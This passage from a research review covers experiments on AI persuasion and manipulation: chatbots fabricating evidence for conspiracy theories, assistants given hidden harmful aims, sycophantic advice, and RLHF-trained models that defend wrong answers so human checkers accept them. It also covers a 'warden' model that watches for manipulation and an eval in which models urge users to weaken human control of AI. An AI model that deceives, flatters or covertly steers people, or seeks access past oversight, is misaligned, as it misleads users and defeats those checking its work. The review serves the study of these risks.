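In all of these trials the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, so they could not show whether it could argue for it equally well. Costello and colleagues tested this in 2026, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people whose confidence in the theory was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, then randomly chose whether the AI would argue for or against it. This avoided comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways. In the first two experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to make up evidence for either side.

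The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Participants' confidence in the conspiracy theory averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size between these changes could be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and had similar results, with confidence rising by 11.9 points or falling by 12.9. The standard model's safeguards gave participants almost no protection, since it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

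One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence. By the end of the conversation the participant was 99% confident and was calling for people to stand up to those in power.

Large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The AI convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it was better at getting people to abandon a theory almost completely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

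In the first experiment, lying did not reduce participants' trust in AI in general, which was measured before they learned that the AI might have misled them. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 points among those who heard arguments for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 among those who heard arguments against it. Participants also thought that the misleading AI made stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was less adversarial than the debunking AI. They probably found it more agreeable because they had chosen theories they half believed, which the debunking AI had to contradict.

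But the difference in trust is small, and in the second experiment it was not quite statistically significant. In the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, trust was slightly higher after debunking, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

People who initially trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. If being misled by AI makes people trust it more, and trust makes them easier to mislead, the effect could grow over time. The resistance of frequent users is evidence against this, though people who are hard to persuade may use AI more.

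These experiments cover only one kind of belief. Someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory might be much harder to talk into it than the undecided people the researchers recruited. Well-known conspiracy theories also have years of published rebuttals that a debunking AI can use. A false rumour about a local official would have no such rebuttals, so correcting it might be less effective.

### What an accuracy instruction can and cannot do

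In the third experiment, 818 people talked to the standard GPT-4o, but this time the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They used an AI system with web access to check the claims in all three experiments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Belief after arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
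|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction greatly reduced GPT-4o's ability to mislead and left its ability to debunk nearly intact. Two changes contributed about equally to the reduction. In 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but raised belief by only 7 or 8 points instead of about 12.

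The researchers did not randomly assign people to the second or third experiment, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But if the younger group had been harder to persuade, the debunking effect should have shrunk too. A bigger limitation is that anyone who wants to mislead people can leave out the instruction.

GPT-4o could still mislead people while saying almost nothing false. It had permission to lie in the first two experiments, but even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, arguing for the theory raised belief by about 11 points. A chatbot arguing that aircraft are spraying chemicals on the public, for example, could truthfully say that governments have tried to change the weather, that officials have run secret experiments on citizens and that some aircraft trails last for hours. It would only have to leave out that the trails are ice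 crystals, which persist when the air is cold and humid enough.

This is selected evidence, as in the example of the prosecutor and the judge. A fact-checker who examined each of the chatbot's claims separately would find them all accurate.

### Noticing a bad explanation

People may notice when facts, even true ones, do not support a conclusion. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well people resist faulty explanations. They had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), see an AI's verdict, and then revise their ratings if they wished. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

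A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler possible explanation is that people who had already judged a headline correctly had little reason to change their ratings when an honest AI agreed with them. The result is therefore compatible with the conspiracy experiments, where participants started out undecided and the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory.

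Participants noticed some bad reasoning, since explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less effective at making them believe false headlines. There was no clear sign that faulty logic also weakened the explanations' effect on belief in true headlines. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no better protected. Those who said they knew a lot about the subject were slightly more likely to believe false headlines when the AI explained why they were supposedly true.

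GPT-3 is now a very old model, but the researchers kept only its better explanations, so participants saw more convincing deception than GPT-3 would usually have produced.

### Which models refuse to mislead

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four much newer models with their developers' normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one model. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

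| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini also lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when they argued against the theory. All of these effects were larger than GPT-4o's, but the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, so the difference may partly reflect information density. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini even though it made false claims half as often, which suggests that lying more did not make the models more convincing.

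When it was supposed to promote the conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. This shows that a very capable model can be hard to use for spreading falsehoods and still be good at correcting them. But a propagandist whose request GPT-5.2 refuses can try another model, including any of the other three, within minutes, and a company that wants to slant its own chatbot can train it to comply.

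Researchers cannot ethically test on real people how well an AI recruits terrorists, but they can measure whether it tries. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, introduces a test for this called the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The test covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers tell a model to persuade a user played by a second AI, and a third AI judges whether each message attempts to persuade. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters 84% of the time.

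In the test, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with serious crimes, but it tried to persuade the simulated user to commit such crimes in 59 of 100 cases. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted this persuasion in around 30% of cases.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped complying with requests to persuade people on these topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The rate had gone up and down across successive Gemini releases, so an improvement in one version may not last into the next. A propagandist can also use freely downloadable models. In a small student project, Begmuratov found that four of them tried to promote conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases.

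A model that refuses to promote terrible crimes may still promote ordinary falsehoods. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the crimes, but Claude Opus 4.6, a later version, promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of its conversations with Costello and colleagues' participants.

In one category of the test, which bears on takeover, the model is told to persuade users to weaken human control of AI, for example by giving the model full access to a computer system. Most of the models that Kowal and colleagues tested in 2025 tried to do so. But as they point out, this shows only whether a model obeys an explicit instruction. A misaligned model seeking such access for itself might refuse when openly told to ask for it, then try to get it quietly while doing months of useful work.

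### What people would post

False beliefs do less damage to public debate if the people who hold them do not share them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the AI, and rated how likely they would be to share the post.

When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased the share who would post in favour by less than 9 points, and these increases could have been due to chance. Gemini had no reliable effect. Even in conversations where the AI followed its instructions, arguing against a theory shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

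Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputations. In support of this, debunking affected posts more than promoting falsehoods did, even among people whose private beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction. If real posts follow the same pattern, corrections would spread further than falsehoods, which would weaken the feedback loops that could damage a society's reasoning.

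Since the posts were imaginary, nobody risked anything by writing them. The experiment also excluded firm believers, who may do much of the posting about conspiracy theories. And a false belief can affect how people vote or whether they vaccinate their children, even if they never mention it online.

### Corrections after the conversation

Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% confident about the aircraft ended up at 10%.

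In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also received a correction of any false claims the AI had made, and the debunking effect survived. This suggests that people don't simply believe whichever AI they talked to last. The corrections therefore gave the truth an advantage it did not have in the original conversations.

People outside the laboratory rarely get corrections this good, because usually nobody tells them that their chatbot was trying to mislead them or rebuts each of its claims. They could ask another chatbot, but it might repeat the falsehood. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and found that the models gave misinformation even after the charity had published articles on the subject.

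The researchers corrected participants immediately for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. In the 2024 study, the effect of debunking lasted at least two months. If false beliefs last as long, people might repeat the claim to friends or act on it before they are corrected, and the correction might then be less effective.

### A second AI that warns the user

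A warning during the conversation could help people before they act on a false belief. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI, called a warden, that reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it detects possible manipulation. The warden cannot block the first AI's messages or see that AI's private reasoning.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which investment fund to choose, which business strategy to propose and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of them, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The improvement was smallest in the hiring decision, where it could have been due to chance.

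The warden also made people suspicious of honest assistants, which lowered the share of right decisions users made with those assistants by 8.6 percentage points. The warden prevents 35 wrong decisions in every 100 conversations with manipulative assistants and causes about 9 in every 100 with honest ones. If all wrong decisions are equally bad, it does more good than harm only when at least about one assistant in five is manipulative (0.2 × 35 = 7, and 0.8 × 8.6 ≈ 7).

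But some mistakes are much worse than others. The manipulative coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder, access that a misaligned AI might want. The warden reduced the assistant's success rate by 39 percentage points. When users with a warden became wary of an honest coding assistant, they usually offered it particular files instead of refusing to help. For this kind of decision, a warden could be worthwhile even if manipulation were rare.

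The warden was a weaker model than the manipulative assistant, which is encouraging because people may need to supervise AI systems more capable than any they fully trust. Wachowiak and colleagues also compared wardens of different capability in simulations where AI models played the users. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the manipulator. But the simulated users often made different choices from real people, so these figures are only a rough guide.

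The experiment did not test whether people became better at spotting manipulation on their own. Someone who avoids a bad investment because a warden warned her is still relying on an AI. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and a biased warden could exploit that trust. A company that slanted its chatbot could also slant the warden.

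## Experiments on whether AI makes people judge worse

A changed belief can reflect better or worse judgment, so researchers need something to compare it with. Some give people problems with a known best answer, some compare people's views with what others concluded after hearing several sides, and some take the AI away and test what people can do alone. The last method comes closest to testing for epistemic corruption, but most of the experiments end when the conversation with the AI ends.

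### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary scenarios each, involving either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. For a purchase, the best option suited the buyer's needs and budget. Of the others, one might not exist, one cost too much, and one had subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

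One version of GPT-4o tried to help the user. A second had the hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Type of decision | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
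| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract puts the rate of harmful financial switches with the neutral assistant at 35.8% instead of 28.3%, but the difference between the assistants is large with either figure. Even the neutral assistant did little to improve financial decisions, since almost as many people switched to a harmful option as to the best one.

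Few participants noticed the assistant's hidden aim. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden aim called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Giving the assistant a list of tactics as well raised the second figure to 29% but did not make people more likely to choose badly. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm. However, they had also told the assistant without the list to consider each user's vulnerabilities and given it a profile of the user's personality, so they did not test a hidden aim alone.

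The scenarios probably made people easier to influence. Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary buyer, so they had no experience to draw on and no money to lose.

Akbulut and colleagues made the choices feel more real. In their financial study, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could stake a bonus payment on their choice. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people most in finance and least in health, where participants chose between two food supplements. The difference may be partly because the comparison group read slanted cards, which were unusually persuasive in the health study.

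In conversations about public policy, telling Gemini to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3% without making it significantly more effective. People tended to change their minds less when Gemini appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it disparaged other people or groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have tried to frighten people who were already resisting. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict results in another.

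The financial study shows that an AI with a covert aim can steer people, but it doesn't show that they chose worse, because neither fund was the wrong choice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study of more ordinary questions, has the same problem. In it, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o about subjects such as loneliness, investing and online privacy. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it or getting them to invest more. In others it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim.

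On average, people's belief in a related statement changed by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction. After upward and downward movements cancelled out, the average change was only about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points. But when the AI had a harmful aim, the odds that a person would move towards the belief it favoured doubled. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have moved that way, about 46 would with doubled odds.

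Shen and colleagues also tested existing automated methods for detecting manipulation on these conversations. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the strongest correlation was only 0.14. Together with the failure of added tactics in the other two studies, this suggests that a filter for manipulative language would miss much of the danger, since an assistant can recommend the wrong fund in a reasonable tone.

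### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone usually chooses to give a chatbot a hidden aim, but chatbots can also mislead people by telling them what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in advice about personal conflicts. The researchers gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had voted that the writer of every post was in the wrong. Across the 11 models, replies affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

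Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an affirming or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
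|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

These are differences between the affirming and critical groups on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. This may be because affirming replies included less about the other person's point of view.

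People trusted a reply more when it was labelled as written by a human, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced their judgement. Someone who is sceptical of AI in general can therefore still be influenced by its reply, for example by becoming more certain that her sister owes her an apology.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a comparison group that received no advice. Suppose a woman who thought about her dispute without advice would rate how right she was at 4.5 out of 7. A one-point gap between the groups could mean that affirmation raised her rating to 5.5 and criticism had no effect, or that affirmation had no effect and criticism lowered it to 3.5. The researchers considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

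Bad judgment is also easier to identify in the imagined disputes, where the forum had reached a verdict, than in the real ones, where the researchers heard only one side and some of the people the chatbot affirmed may have been right.

Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more inclined to ask the same source again. If developers train models on such ratings, they reward the kind of advice that made people less willing to apologise.

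### How agreement can pass for evidence

People may become too confident after talking to an agreeable chatbot, even if they don't want to be flattered. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this as biased sampling. Someone tells the chatbot her theory, and it gives her examples that fit. If she thinks they are a fair sample of the world, she will treat them as confirmation.

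Suppose she sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. She is 60% confident that the numbers must rise by two and 40% confident that they need only be even. The second rule is the true one, and a fifth of the sequences it allows happen to rise by two. She mentions her favoured theory, and the chatbot obligingly offers 8, 10, 12. If she believes it picked this at random from the sequences the rule allows, Bayes' rule tells her to become 88% confident:

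0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.88

A second such example raises her confidence to 97%. She has reasoned correctly from a false assumption about where the examples came from. Two randomly chosen sequences would have had a 96% chance of including at least one that ruled out her theory.

Batista and Griffiths prove that a group of people in this position makes no progress on average. Suppose 100 people start with the same beliefs, and 60 name the wrong theory and 40 the right one. The chatbot gives all 60 a sequence that rises by two. By chance, it also gives one to 8 of the 40, while the other 32 see a sequence that rules out the wrong theory. Now 68 people are 88% confident in the wrong theory, up from 60%, and 32 have rejected it, so the group's average confidence in it is still 60%.

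In one experiment, 557 people had three rounds with GPT-5.1 to discover a rule, which was "even numbers". Of those who saw random even sequences, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with GPT-5.1's default behaviour, about the same as the 8.4% who found it when the model was told to confirm their guesses. The default model also inflated people's confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic one.

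More people dropped out of the random-sequence group before giving a final confidence rating, though too few to explain a fivefold gap. A bigger limitation is that confirming evidence is unusually misleading in this puzzle, whereas in ordinary life a wrong theory often fails when someone acts on it. The median participant also spent only 5.4 minutes on the study.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) provides similar evidence from more practical problems. Novices working on problem-solving tasks rated statements about the subject before and after using a chatbot. Across 576 pairs of ratings, a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic chatbot did. Each person rated many statements, so the number of people was much smaller than 576. The comparison also doesn't show whether the more sycophantic chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

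### When flattering advice still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the comparison with no chatbot, and their results were much more encouraging. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that economists often study, including dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and revising a probability in light of evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no AI, with a standard chatbot or with one told to be more sycophantic.

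The standard chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the choices would move apart, as they should if AI pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

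In tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. Suppose a chatbot's honest forecast for a share is a 5% rise, but it says 7% because the user is hopeful. A user who has learned to expect two points of flattery subtracts them and gets 5%. If a new version adds four points and says 9%, she still subtracts two and gets 7%. If they are right, flattery does harm mainly when it exceeds what people are used to. Their explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly showed more convergence than others.

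This defence would be weaker against a slant people do not expect. Users can learn that chatbots flatter them because it happens in most conversations and they know what they wanted to hear. They have no such experience with a company's hidden preference about one law.

Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which complicates the idea that people want ever more flattery. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where participants preferred an affirming chatbot to one that disapproved. People may like about as much flattery as current models provide. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

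The other disagreement is harder to resolve because the studies asked about different things. Being told you are right about a quarrel protects your self-image, which a stock-market forecast rarely does. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions and found no significant difference between those and the others, but deciding whether to share money with a stranger is still different from deciding whether to apologise to a friend.

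People can also make better decisions without getting better at judging. In the tasks with a correct answer, participants' choices converged more when the chatbot had mentioned a number close to the correct answer. Some may simply have used that number, which is sensible when the advice is good but doesn't show how well they would handle the next problem alone.

### Public deliberation as a standard

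Most political questions have no agreed correct answer to check people's views against, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers survey a representative group of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. This comes close to a practical version of Tarsney's test of what a person would believe after seeing the evidence and having time to think. People who disagree about a policy can still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form an opinion about it.

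The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, clean energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. Each of 4,088 people talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade.

Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others.

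But deliberation and AI had different effects on disagreement. In the polls, opinions on a proposal became less spread out, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. After the AI conversations, the gap between the parties was unchanged and opinions were slightly more spread out, though the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the group that discussed travel.

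An average can hide this difference. If two people rate a proposal at 4 and 6, deliberation might move them to 5.5 and 6.5, and a chatbot might move them to 4 and 8. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but the two people end up closer together after deliberation and further apart after using the chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot is less likely to contradict its user than a stranger from the other party is. Their experiment did not test this explanation, and Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a sycophantic chatbot brought choices together counts somewhat against it.

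The standard has weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot with better information might be right to move people in the opposite direction from a poll. Because the comparison covers many proposals, a model could match deliberation on almost all of them and still be slanted on the one its developer cares about. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large departure individually, especially any that would benefit the developer.

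### Errors that checkers miss

Researchers can test judgement directly by asking people whether an AI's answer to a factual question, or a piece of its code, is right. Wen and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human approval.) They gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long passage, or its solutions to programming problems, from before and after the model was trained this way.

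The training made people more likely to accept the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried checker would run.

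The errors in this experiment had become harder to find, but people had not become worse at checking, and more time or better tools might have made up the difference. The models were also small and are now old. Later results from GPT-5.1 and the number puzzle show that a far more capable model can still leave people confident and wrong by default. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of 102 models is more reassuring about the trend, but it measured agreement with the user, and a model can hide a mistake without agreeing with the user.

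### What people can do without the AI

To find out whether relying on AI weakens people's own skills, researchers must test them without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their usual materials. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only their usual materials. The hint version largely prevented this loss.

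In a smaller trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the task, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to supervise AI that writes it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who simply had it write the code.

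Both trials show people failing to acquire a skill, which matches Kidd's point that people can miss out on good intellectual habits by never developing them. Evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the two periods without random assignment, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could explain the fall.

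This kind of harm can occur without deception. The Turkish students would have had the same reason to stop practising even if the chatbot had always been right. Deception would make the harm worse in two ways. First, a system with the goal of making people depend on it can encourage them to, as some of the assistants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* were instructed to do. Second, a deceptive system can choose which answers to get wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers are wrong, and a developer who has kept in practice catches 3 of them, while one who relies on AI catches 2. If the errors are accidental, relying on AI makes her miss one more. A system that had learned which answers she never checks could put all five errors in those answers and make them all favour the same side.

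The skill trials tested people on the subject they had studied with AI, so they do not show whether a student who relied on a chatbot for algebra becomes more gullible about the news. The experiments on hidden aims and sycophancy did not test this either. A direct test would give people a flattering or slanted assistant for several months, then have them judge unfamiliar claims on unrelated subjects without it. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a decline of 0.1 standard deviations, which could still matter across a whole population. With 26 people in each group, as in the trial with software developers, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

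## Field experiments over weeks of ordinary use

One experiment comes close to the first half of that test. Velez and colleagues gave people a slanted assistant for eight weeks, but then measured their opinions rather than their judgement.

An experiment built around one paid conversation shows how far people move once a chatbot has argued with them. It can't show how often that would happen in ordinary life, because the researchers arrange the conversation. The effect on a whole population depends on both:

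average effect = share of people reached × average effect on each person reached

If an argument moves each listener by 9 points but only one user in 20 hears it, the average user moves by 0.45 points, so results from a single conversation could overstate the danger. They could also understate it if trust and repetition strengthen the effect. Records of real use capture natural behaviour, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they weren't designed to reveal causes. A field experiment adds random assignment to conditions close to natural use.

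### Eight weeks with a hidden opinion

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform similar to commercial ones, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks they paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that it would be familiar before the researchers used it to try to influence anyone. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

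In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used a chatbot with confidential instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income. It was told to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot during that time. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

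The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy target. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Even so, the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see it mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economic news story in the daily digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, and it had done so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

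| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in opinion (five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

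The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. On the yes-or-no vote, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point shift against the intended direction to a 3.7-point shift toward it. If every voter used the same chatbot, a shift near the top of that range would decide many elections, and a one-point shift would decide a few.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Scarce exposure explains only part of the gap. If the chatbot influenced only the 60% who saw it mention basic income, it moved each of them by an average of:

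0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues used a stricter count that included only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. The covert instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 per person reached. Either estimate is less than a fifth of the 0.36 that the open conversation produced. If exposure had been the only difference between the covert and open conversations, the covert effect would have been about 0.22 (0.60 × 0.36).

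The models were capable of persuading people. In a separate test with paid survey participants, one open conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. But the covert chatbot had much less room to argue, because a couple of sentences added to an answer about something else cannot contain the dozens of factual claims that made chatbots persuasive in the laboratory.

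Time probably mattered too. People rated the open conversation's subject minutes after it ended, whereas people in the covert group might have last seen a remark about basic income weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of the people who took that survey had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within the previous 24 hours. Among them, the covert remarks had an effect of about 0.14 per person reached, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Among those with an opening in the previous week, the effect was 0.087. This pattern is consistent with an effect that faded quickly, but the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening, and they chose this comparison after seeing the data.

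The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew with repetition. The researchers also used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the covert chatbot would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This compares roughly two brief remarks with one, so it is weak evidence about the months of daily conversation that Barnes imagined.

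### When the user brings up the subject

A smaller experiment on the same platform found a much larger effect from a hidden slant. In July, before the main study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of the 4,423 people enrolled, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and to leave out the harms unless the user mentioned them. It gave the rest a balanced account.

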